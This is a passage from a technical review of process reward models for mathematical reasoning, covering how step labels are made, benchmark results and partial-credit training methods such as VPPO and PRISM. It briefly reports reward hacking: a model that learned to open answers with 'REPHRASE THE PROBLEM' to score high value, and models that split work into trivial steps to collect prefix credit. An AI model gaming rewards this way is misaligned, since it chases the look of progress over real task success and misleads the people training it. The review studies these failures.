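Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover policy. They argue that the policy's own progress is a poor choice for an additional reward because outcome rewards already teach it on average. This is compatible with VinePPO's results, since VinePPO's benefit would come from less noise and not from a different average update. Their reward for a step is

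Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy and μ the prover. Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change that the step makes to the prover's chance of success, and α sets the weight of this change.

A prover can be too strong to be useful. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4. If a prover makes four attempts with the same policy and succeeds when any of them does, the step raises its chance from 0.59 to 0.87, so the step's progress is 0.28. With 32 attempts, the prover succeeds more than 99.9% of the time even without the step, so the step gets almost no credit. A very weak prover is no more useful, because it fails with or without the step.

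Setlur and colleagues make this precise for an idealised update in which all values are known:

improvement ≥ c · E[ Var(A^μ) + mean(A^μ · A^π) ]

The variance and mean run over the steps the policy might write next, E averages over starting points, and c is a positive constant that depends on the learning rate. The variance is large when the prover separates the policy's better steps from its worse ones. The second term is negative if the prover tends to rank steps in the opposite order from the policy's own chances of success. The formula does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy. In the paper's experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for training both a 2-billion and a 9-billion-parameter model, even though both models soon became better than the prover.

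The researchers trained a network to predict the prover's progress so that they would not have to run completions during training. Accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed about a sixth as much training to match the outcome-only run. They attribute these gains to exploration, since a progress reward can reinforce a useful beginning even in a failed response. The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

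When they instead rewarded the prover's value itself, the model learned to begin its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which has a high value but makes no progress.

A prover can also change how much credit a lucky step gets. In response C, the false 7 made progress of +0.8 because the policy never corrected its earlier mistake. Suppose a prover corrects all earlier mistakes 90% of the time and otherwise behaves like the policy. Its value is 0.92 before the third step, 1 after the false 7 and 0.90 after the correct 6. The false step's progress is now +0.08, and the correct step's is −0.02. This removes most of the undeserved credit, but the false step still gets more credit than the correct one.

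### Why the labels go wrong

Hard labels have a similar problem when a step counts as right if any completion succeeds. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a valid step on a difficult problem, eight completions will label that step wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. If it repairs an invalid step 20% of the time, eight completions will label that step right with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

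**Illustration: how often the rule mislabels a step, with assumed success rates**

| Completions per step | Valid step (5% succeed) labelled wrong | Invalid step (20% succeed) labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 66% | 83% |
| 32 | 19% | over 99% |

Sampling more completions makes both the valid and the invalid step more likely to pass, while a stricter rule makes both less likely to pass. If a step needs at least two successes out of eight, the invalid step passes only 50% of the time, but the valid step fails 94% of the time. No threshold can separate these two steps correctly, because the invalid one is more likely to lead to success.

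Real labels show signs of this. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four completions. Accuracy fell as they added more completions, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

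Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give an example in which the sixth step contains an obvious error, but the completer repairs it and reaches the right answer. They also estimated success rates for 1,000 steps that people had labelled, and some steps marked incorrect still had successful completions.

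To fix this, they divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone, and accept the step if the ratio is above 0.5. Suppose the valid step above belongs to a problem that the completer solves 5% of the time, and the invalid step to one that it solves 80% of the time. The ratios are 1 and 0.25, so the new rule labels both correctly. The rule works here because the ratio measures how the chance of success has changed since the start, which is closer to progress than to value. If both steps belonged to the same problem, though, the invalid one would still have the higher ratio.

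### Labels from completions, an AI judge and people

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on labels from three sources. They labeled 860,000 responses twice, once using completions and once using a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. The human labels came from the public data of Lightman and colleagues.

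They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. ProcessBench is a collection of 3,400 responses in which people marked the first error, if any. A PRM has to find that error or recognise that there is none, and its F1 score is high only if it does well on both flawed and correct responses. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM picks one of eight responses to each problem and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

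| Source of labels | Labelled responses | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them, but the worst for picking right answers. The comparison between completions and the AI judge is cleaner because both methods were used on the same responses, whereas the human labels differ in their problems and responses as well as their source. However, the human labels came only from MATH problems, and the PRM trained on them still did best on harder ones.

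Completion labels worked much less well on hard problems. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, they gave the best score of the three, 74.0. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, they gave 19.8, against 36.1 for the AI judge's labels and 44.3 for human labels. On these harder problems, the PRM trained on completion labels recognised only 54% of the fully correct responses as correct, while the one trained on the judge's labels recognised 95%. One would expect this if valid steps on hard problems often have no successful completion.

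The reversal in best-of-8 selection is much smaller. Only one percentage point separates the three PRMs, and choosing the most common of the eight answers did better than any of them, at 66.2%. Still, there is a good reason to expect the reversal. Zhang and colleagues manually checked responses with right answers and found that a substantial share had flawed reasoning, especially on harder problems. A PRM that rejects such responses may lose right answers. A PRM trained on completions predicts whether the answer will be right, which is all this test measures.

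Zhang and colleagues' method of combining step scores may even have hidden part of the difference. They multiplied the scores of all steps, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But successive values are all predictions of the same final result, so multiplying them counts that result repeatedly. When they used only the last step's score, PRMs trained on completions did significantly better, while the others did worse.

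Zhang and colleagues also kept only the responses where completions and the AI judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion labels. Requiring the two methods to agree therefore removes many bad labels, though it can't remove mistakes that both make.

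### Errors flagged too early and too late

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied where completion labels place the first error. They applied four completers to the responses in ProcessBench, with eight completions per step, and compared the first step that had no successful completion with the step people had marked as the first error. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from the beginning. They call a completer's success rate on these attempts its self-confidence.

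Some labels placed the first error too early because the completer failed to finish a response that was correct so far. Ding and colleagues call this underestimation, and it occurred mostly on problems the completer rarely solved. In overestimation, the completer repairs the first error and succeeds, so the label comes too late, after further errors have accumulated. For a strong Qwen model, late labels clustered on problems it usually solved, while for a Llama model they were spread more evenly. If used as rewards, early labels would penalise some correct steps, and late labels would reward the first error as a lucky step.

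The labels were most reliable on problems the completer usually solved. When they were wrong on those problems, they tended to place the first error too late, and small delays were more common than large ones. Ding and colleagues therefore label steps only on problems where the completer's self-confidence is high. They also give each of the last two steps before the apparent error a graded label, which is the step's success rate divided by the self-confidence, capped at 1. The true error is often in one of these steps, so the graded label marks them as doubtful instead of correct.

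The changes raised a PRM's score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, similar to what Zhang and colleagues achieved with human labels. This shows that much of the noise in completion labels is avoidable. Part of the improvement probably comes from choosing problems on which value and validity mostly agree. The method provides no step labels for failed responses to problems that the completer rarely solves. Most responses to those problems fail, so partial credit would be most useful there.

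### If the right answer is the goal

These are all reasons to doubt that value measures validity. Setlur and colleagues argue that validity is the wrong thing to measure. In their view, step rewards exist to raise the number of correct final answers, and a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover a correct answer. If so, training should use value and the changes in it, and validity is only a proxy for them.

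The case for scoring steps by their chance of success is strong. A perfect judge of validity would accept a correct calculation that leads nowhere and reject a wrong first guess, even if testing that guess is how the model finds the solution. Validity labels would therefore discourage a sensible way of searching. The best-of-8 results are weak evidence for the same view, since the labels that were worst for finding errors were slightly better for choosing answers.

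But the goal is rarely just to get the training problems right. Credit based on value, like an outcome reward, exposes a habit such as the rounding up in response C only if training includes problems where it gives a wrong answer. A judge that recognises 100/15 = 7 as an error can catch it from that problem alone. In a proof, or any other work that someone else must check, valid steps are also part of the goal.

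Values also go out of date. As a model improves, it may learn to repair an error that used to be fatal, so the faulty step's value rises even though the step is still wrong. A PRM trained on an earlier model's completions will not reflect this change. Wang and colleagues may have seen this problem on MATH. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 responses with their PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. After training, the PRM gave 41.1% and the most common answer 42.3%. They suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

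## Can trained step scorers tell invalid steps from valid ones?

Researchers test how well step scorers detect invalid steps, such as 100/15 = 7, by comparing their scores with human labels for the same steps.

### How scorers are built

Most PRMs are classifiers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A special marker follows each step, and a language model encodes everything up to the marker as a list of numbers. A small added network turns that list into the probability that the step is correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the scorer gives a step a 0.9 chance of being correct, the loss is 0.1 when the label agrees and 2.3 when it doesn't. After training, the scorer predicts that the first error is the first step whose probability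 falls below a threshold. It scores all the steps in one pass through the response, which takes little compute.

A generative judge writes a critique of a step before giving a verdict. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one from PRM800K, the public set of human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote four critiques of each labelled case, checking where the step's data came from, whether the step fitted the earlier ones and whether its calculations were right. *R-PRM* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels, then used DPO to make critiques with correct verdicts more likely than those with wrong ones. To score a step, the judge writes ten critiques and averages the probability it gives to "yes" in each, so a ten-step response takes 100 critiques. *GPRM* (2026) also gives its judge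 the verdicts on all earlier steps, including any mistakes already marked.

An implicit PRM needs only the outcome of each response. It calculates the score of a step from two language models:

step score = β · Σ log( π_φ(token) / π_ref(token) )

π_φ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, β is a scaling constant, and the sum runs over the tokens in the step. Training raises the total over all steps when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method by Ganqu Cui and others, takes its step rewards from such a model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that adding up the scores spreads credit equally over the steps, regardless of which step decided the outcome. As with GRPO, the three correct counts in response A would be penalized along with the final slip.

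### What the benchmarks ask

The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed responses and one on fully correct ones. A scorer with accuracies of 40% and 90% gets 55, and one that accepts every step gets 0. Many solutions in the benchmark reach the right answer despite containing an error. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports that annotators found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of right-answer solutions to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.

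*PRMBench* (2025) tests a scorer's verdict on every step of a solution. Language models inserted particular types of error into solutions, and people checked the results. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark has over 6,000 problems and 80,000 step labels. The error categories are simplicity (redundant and circular steps), soundness (false or inconsistent steps), and sensitivity (missing conditions and misleading information). The overall score averages an F1 for correct steps and an F1 for erroneous ones. Because PRMBench's solutions come from PRM800K, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves PRMs trained on that dataset out of its PRMBench comparison.

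General-purpose language models that reason before answering now do better on ProcessBench than the best specialised PRMs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in *LSR-Ben* and also built a similar benchmark of 3,595 responses to science and logic problems.

| Scorer | ProcessBench F1 | Science and logic F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
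| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |

A paper by She and colleagues lists an older, even higher score of 87.9 for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and *GPRM* still includes it in its comparison. Differences in prompts may explain part of the gap. The paper's own judge scored 70.4, compared with 56.5 for a classifier of the same size trained on PRM800K. Writing critiques probably helps, but the judge also learned from a model ten times its size and had ten attempts at each step. On PRMBench, o1-mini scored 68.8 and the judge scored 66.8.

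Every scorer in the table does much worse outside mathematics, and the drop is largest for the PRMs, most of which were trained only on mathematics. PRMs and language models also tend to make different mistakes. In the flawed science and logic responses, the four best PRMs accepted every step up to and including the first error 53% of the time on average, and flagged a step before it 23% of the time. For the four best language models, the figures were 27% and 29%. GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early in 42% of these responses. If these verdicts were used as rewards, the PRMs would more often reward invalid steps, while GPT-5.5 would often withhold credit from valid ones.

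Invalid steps are harder to find in long tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs by AI agents that repair software or operate a computer. These runs average about 30 steps and can reach 200. The best of six leading language models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such labels did better than all six, so the low figures partly reflect a lack of suitable training. The task is also somewhat ambiguous, since the annotators did not always agree on which step was the first mistake.

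### Why PRMs accept too many steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace the missed errors to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are labelled correct, but only 14.2% of the responses are correct throughout, since a response with many good steps can still contain a mistake. Cross-entropy training treats each step separately, so a scorer can fit most of the labels by accepting nearly every step that looks reasonable. They compared the verdicts of five scorers on PRMBench.

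| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The first PRM in the table is widely used, and 89.4% of the steps it accepts are correct. Accepting every step would do nearly as well, because these rates imply that about 86% of all steps in the test are correct.

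The imbalance in PRM800K is at most part of the explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned from a different dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built from completions and an AI judge, although that dataset may be similarly unbalanced. GenPRM, which writes critiques, has the opposite problem and rejects almost half of the correct steps. The 30.7% is probably too low as a measure of how well Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognises invalid steps, because PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors, and this PRM scores much lower on simplicity (52.1) than on soundness (71.0). On ProcessBench, where the errors arose naturally, it finds the exact first error in 55% to 72% of flawed responses, depending on problem difficulty.

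### Why failed responses are the hard case

The accuracy of partial credit depends on both the scorer and the share of steps that are correct. Suppose a PRM accepts 95.4% of correct steps and 69.3% of incorrect ones, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does on PRMBench. The table applies these rates to 100 steps from PRM800K, where about 73% of steps are correct, and to 100 steps from failed responses that make a mistake a third of the way through and base every later step on it.

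**Illustration: what the scorer would credit in 100 steps**

| Correct steps among the 100 | Correct steps credited | Incorrect steps credited | Share of credited steps that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 70 | 19 | 79% |
| 34 | 32 | 46 | 41% |

In the failed responses, the same scorer gives most of the credit to incorrect steps. In both cases, it improves little on crediting every step, which would make 73% of the credited steps correct in the first case and 34% in the failed responses. This calculation combines the 73% from PRM800K with acceptance rates from PRMBench, and the 34% is an assumption. A scorer's acceptance rates may well differ in real failed responses, where a step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

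### A ceiling on choosing the best response

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting incorrect work does more harm than rejecting correct work. Their proof concerns best-of-N selection with a scorer that simply accepts or rejects each response. Let p be the share of responses that are right and α the share of wrong responses that the scorer accepts. If it accepts every right response, the accepted ones consist of a share p that is right and a share (1 − p)α that is wrong. The choice among them is random, so with many responses the chance of picking a right one approaches

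p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, this ceiling is 46%, however many responses the model writes. A scorer that rejects every wrong response but also half of the right ones has no such ceiling. Its chance of success is about 78% with eight responses and over 99% with 32, because the more responses the model writes, the more likely the scorer is to accept at least one right one.

The asymmetry is less clear when a scorer makes both kinds of mistake. If β is the share of right responses it rejects, the ceiling becomes p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α). With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, rejecting half of the right responses lowers the ceiling from 81% to 68%. We can't use the PRMBench rates for α and β, because those rates describe single steps rather than whole responses. If a response passes only when all its steps do, and the errors are independent, a scorer that accepts 95.4% of correct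 steps would accept only 62% of correct ten-step responses. Rejecting correct work also matters more for partial credit than for selection, because a valid step in a failed response gets no credit if the scorer rejects it.

### Training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM to rank steps. Each training example has a problem, the steps so far, and two possible next steps, one correct and one incorrect. The loss is

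−log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ )

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the incorrect step scores higher or nearly as high. Because each pair contains one step of each kind, accepting everything no longer helps.

PRM800K provides about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from the same response and treat it as an incorrect next step, which gives about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. For example, in a solution to a quadratic equation, the incorrect step might state the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. They train first on pairs that the PRM already separates clearly, then on closer ones, and leave out any pair in which it scores the incorrect step higher.

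The added pairs can teach the scorer to reject a valid step for skipping work, since a root stated too early may still be correct. This might discourage unsupported answers, but it could also penalise a model that solves a problem in fewer steps. Ranking also suits a search among alternative next steps better than it suits partial credit, where the scorer has to judge a step in a failed response without a better alternative for comparison.

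On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of incorrect steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The model's overall score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. When trained with ordinary cross-entropy and added data, the model still accepted 67.0% of incorrect steps, so the change in loss function seems to matter. At PRISM's rates, 49% of the credited steps in the failed responses above would be correct, instead of 41%.

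The ProcessBench results look more like a trade of one kind of error for another. On the MATH problems, the PRM found the first error in 72.6% of flawed responses, up from 67.0%, but accepted only 82.0% of correct ones, down from 91.1%. Its F1 score stayed at about 77 on those problems and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems.

On mathematics and programming problems, PRISM improved best-of-N selection and guided search, in which the PRM helps decide which partial solutions to continue. Agrawal and colleagues also used the PRM as the reward in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on grade-school problems was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% when the original PRM was the reward. Accuracy was also higher by smaller amounts on two other tests, but slightly lower on two more.

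### Scoring a solution without its question

A scorer may also accept an invalid step because the response as a whole reads like a good solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by altering the scorers' input. They removed the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with the wrong questions and replaced the numbers in questions with random ones.

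Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Keeping only the final answer changed them far more, and on grade-school problems, changing the numbers in the question affected scores more than removing the question. A PRM's ranking of the responses to a problem also changed least when the question was removed. The table shows how often the top-scoring response was correct, averaged over four benchmarks. A PRM chose among 16 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a scorer trained on outcomes chose among eight from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

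| What the scorer sees | Qwen responses | Llama responses |
|---|---|---|
| Question and response | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Response only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Response with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| No scorer, one response | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Without the question, both scorers kept most of their advantage over a single response. Xu and colleagues conclude that scorers mainly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it correctly solves the problem. However, a reader can often infer the question from the solution. Anyone who reads response D to the counting problem can see that it counts multiples of 3 and 5 up to 100, and can check the arithmetic. A good scorer's ratings should also change when the numbers in the question change, because a correct solution then becomes wrong. The results are therefore consistent with both a scorer that checks the steps against each other and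 one that responds only to style.

A check of internal consistency could reject 100/15 = 7, but it would still miss a misread condition if the rest of the solution was consistent with it. The PRMs in the study date from 2024. Xu and colleagues also used only the score of the last step, so their experiments are better evidence of how well PRMs judge whole responses than of how well they find a particular error.

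### Learning to find errors without step labels

Human step labels are expensive, and labels from completions have the faults described in the previous section. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead trains a PRM from outcomes alone, on the principle that a response is wrong if at least one of its steps is wrong. The PRM predicts the probability pₜ that the response contains an error by step t. When the highest of these predictions was used as the prediction for the whole response, the PRM soon learned to make useful predictions only at the last step. At that step it can use the whole response, so it can fit the outcome labels without locating the error.

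The paper therefore uses a weighted sum:

predicted probability that the response is wrong = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

α sets how strongly the sum favours the highest predictions. Suppose the four steps of response A have predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the last step gets 94% of the weight and the sum is 0.85. With α = 1, the last step gets 42% and the sum is 0.45. Since A is wrong, training raises the sum, and a larger α puts more of the blame on the three correct counts.

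On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained this way scored 40.2, compared with 32.5 for an implicit PRM trained on the same responses and 38.1 for the best method using completions. All three scores are well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with human labels. The method came close to full step supervision in a separate experiment on PRM800K, where a response counted as correct only if people had accepted its steps. Labels based on final answers are less reliable because they count flawed positives such as response C as correct, which trains the PRM to accept response C's rounding errors.

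Other outcome-trained scorers need a rule for judging steps from their scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies a step by how much the score changes across it. This change measures progress, so even a perfect predictor of the outcome would favour the false 7 in response C because it leads to the right answer.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or known answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error, and a minus sign after the error itself. A 14-billion-parameter language model gives a probability to each sign, and the product of these probabilities measures how plausible that error position is. The method scores about 13 responses together, so the marked responses at the start serve as examples for the rest. The PRM, which is built on the same language model, learns to choose the positions that make the whole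 batch most plausible. This objective alone favours degenerate answers, such as placing every error at the first step or finding no errors, so the researchers penalise batches in which more than three quarters of the responses get such answers.

The resulting PRM scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four parts of ProcessBench, about 11 points higher on average than the same language model judging responses one at a time. But it correctly located the first error in only 34% to 44% of flawed responses. The training signal comes entirely from the language model's own judgements, so training probably wouldn't correct a mistake that the model consistently judges to be correct.

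The ability to recognise invalid steps made almost no difference when Gadetsky and colleagues used process reward models (PRMs) to choose among eight responses. Their PRM averaged 60.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, and nine supervised PRMs averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Two of those nine, Math-Shepherd's PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averaged 60.4% and 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5. A good result in best-of-8 selection is therefore very weak evidence that a PRM can recognise an invalid step.

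## How can a wrong response be credited up to its first error?

A scorer can support partial credit if it can find the first error, even if it doesn't score every step reliably. ProcessBench tests the ability to find that error, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that most training methods instead treat the raw step scores as rewards to maximise. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a PRM only to locate the first error in a wrong response.

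Wrong responses contain a fair amount of correct work to recover. Liu and colleagues ran the PRM on 3,000 wrong responses from the training of a 4-billion-parameter model. The PRM identified at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them, and the correct prefix averaged 34% of the steps.

### From the first error to an advantage

VPPO's prompt tells the model to label its work "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and a program splits the response at these labels. Responses with the right answer need no further inspection. In a wrong response, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each step, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. The last token of the correct prefix then earns a reward of α = 0.5, half as much as a right answer. Since each token shares in the rewards that come after it, the credits are:

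- 1 for every token of a response with the right answer
- 0.5 for every token in the correct prefix of a wrong response
- 0 for every token from the first error onwards

VPPO computes each token's advantage by subtracting the group mean from the token's credit. To find this mean, it averages the credits within each response, then averages the results over the group. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because graded credits can make that so small that the advantages become very large. An optional last step, clipping, raises any negative advantage in a correct prefix to zero.

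Suppose all steps in responses A to D have the same length and the PRM finds the first error in both A and B. A's average credit is 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 and B's is 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, while C and D each get 1. The group mean is 0.656. If the group contained only A and B, the mean would be 0.3125.

| Steps | GRPO without the standard deviation, A to D | VPPO, A to D | VPPO, A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
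| Correct prefixes of A and B | −0.5 | −0.156 | +0.1875 |
| A and B from the first error on | −0.5 | −0.656 | −0.3125 |
| All steps of C and D | +0.5 | +0.344 | – |

In the mixed group, VPPO still penalises the correct counts, though much less than the errors. Clipping would raise the correct counts' advantage from −0.156 to 0. Without clipping, a correct prefix gets a positive advantage only when the group mean is below 0.5. If correct prefixes make up 34% of wrong responses, this happens when fewer than about 40% of the responses are right, or at most three in a group of eight. Partial credit therefore has the most effect on problems the model usually fails, and it provides a training signal that GRPO lacks when every response fails.

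Response C keeps full credit, including for its two rounding errors, because VPPO checks only failed responses. That credit also affects the correct steps elsewhere in the group. The advantages for starting with 33 now total +0.03 across A, B and D, while the false 34 gets +0.34 from C alone. The update still favours the false count, though less strongly than under GRPO.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, prefix credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn. At each of H steps the model chooses between two options, and only one sequence of choices reaches the right answer. A model that starts by guessing finds that sequence once in 2^H attempts, or about once in a million for 20 steps, and it learns nothing from an outcome reward until then. With prefix credit it can learn one step at a time, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in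 proportion to H. This is compatible with the theorem by Jia and colleagues, since the coverage term in their bound would itself be 2^H here. But the proof assumes a perfect detector and a single path to the answer that contains every correct prefix, so it doesn't cover valid steps that lead nowhere or mistakes that the model can repair.

### When the PRM flags the wrong step

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 by testing the PRM on ProcessBench responses with wrong answers. The PRM placed the first error too late in 7.3% of them and too early in 25.0%, and found no error in 4.5%. They consider only late placement harmful, because VPPO then rewards an invalid step. If the PRM finds no error, VPPO gives the response no prefix credit.

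This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding lucky steps, but a false alarm penalizes the valid steps after it. In the mixed group, those steps get −0.656, which is lower than GRPO's −0.5 because credit for other prefixes has raised the group mean. Missed errors can also hurt valid steps. If the PRM accepted the false 7 in response B and the sum that follows from it, it would find no error, and B's two correct counts would lose their credit.

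### Splitting the work into more steps

The first version of VPPO rewarded the whole correct prefix, and the number of steps in the model's responses grew substantially. A step that contains an error earns no credit, even for correct work before the error. The model can earn credit for that work by splitting a long step into several short ones, so that the correct work becomes part of the prefix. In one example, a model trained this way took 26 numbered steps to solve a problem about composite functions. In one of those steps, it only stated that the composite function had to be found.

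To prevent this, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the end of the prefix, cutting off as many tokens as the problem statement contains. The model trained with this version solved the same problem in four steps. The cut also raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's average score from 34.4% to 35.4%. Cutting a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and cutting a tenth of the response gave 34.5%.

They explain that the extra steps now fall into an unrewarded buffer before the error, but this is probably only part of the answer. If splitting a step moves the error boundary 60 tokens later, the rewarded part still grows by 60 tokens, provided the prefix is longer than the buffer. However, the tokens that start the new steps near the error no longer earn credit, so training reinforces them less. The buffer also removes legitimate credit, and in a response as short as those to the counting problem,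 it could cover the whole prefix.

### How much prefix credit helps

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition problems and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per question. One comparison method, a mixed reward, adds a response's average PRM score to its outcome reward and gives every token the same advantage. In the main results, VPPO used clipping only for the instruction-tuned model. The last column shows VPPO with that choice reversed for each model.

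| Model | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | Mixed reward | VPPO | VPPO, opposite clipping choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| 8B base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| 4B instruction-tuned | 42.9 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 44.0 |

VPPO beat ordinary GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Some of this lead comes from leaving out the standard deviation. When GRPO leaves it out too, VPPO's lead is 1.0 to 1.5 points. The main results also use the clipping choice that scored higher on these same benchmarks. With the opposite choice, the lead shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.7 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the lead comes from a single competition. VPPO was ahead in all of these comparisons, so prefix credit probably helps, but the effect looks small.

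The mixed reward did worse than GRPO on all three models, even though it used the same PRM, so how a method uses the step scores matters a good deal. The size of the reward also matters. For the 4-billion-parameter base model, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave nearly the same average, but 0.9 reduced it to 33.0%, below GRPO. At that value, a wrong response with a correct beginning gets almost as much reward as a right one.

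The gains were larger when the models had many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on two AIME competitions, the models solved 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 percentage points more problems when trained with VPPO than with GRPO. With 8 and 16 attempts, though, the instruction-tuned model did slightly worse with VPPO. Larger gains with more attempts would make sense if prefix credit preserves approaches that haven't worked yet. In one of the paper's examples, two responses calculate the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. The right one differentiates the numerator and denominator. The wrong one expands eˣ and cos x as series, which would also work, but then turns x²/2 + x²/2 into x² + x²/2. GRPO discourages the whole attempt, whereas VPPO penalizes the faulty simplification most heavily.

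### One number for the whole response

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use the first error to rank wrong responses against each other. In their method, SGPO, a judge model compares a response with a reference solution and finds the first error. If s is the share of steps before it, the reward is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − γ)))

With the constants β = 10 and γ = 0.5, the reward rises steeply around the halfway point, so response A earns 0.92 and response B earns 0.50. In a group of only these two, GRPO's normalisation turns the rewards into +1 for every token of A and −1 for every token of B. Training would then make A's wrong total more likely and B's correct counts less likely. Like outcome rewards, this method relies on other responses to correct such mistakes.

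SGPO uses these rewards only when every response in a group is wrong, so a response given partial credit is never compared with a correct one. It also uses them only in the first three of 12 passes through the training problems. Across five models, SGPO's average over nine benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than GRPO's. The 2.5-point gain came from the best-tuned runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Over four repeated runs with each of two judges, that model averaged 64.6% with one judge and 64.9% with the other, about one point above GRPO's 63.7%. The gains were also uneven. A 14-billion-parameter model did better overall but fell from 43.2% to 38.7% on Chinese graduate entrance examinations.

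Liu and colleagues tested an earlier version of this method, and it did worse than GRPO on two of their three models. However, they used constants from its developers that would give response A a reward of about 0.000004. In a group that contains right answers, this is practically no partial credit, so the comparison is weak evidence against SGPO.

### Penalising every wrong step

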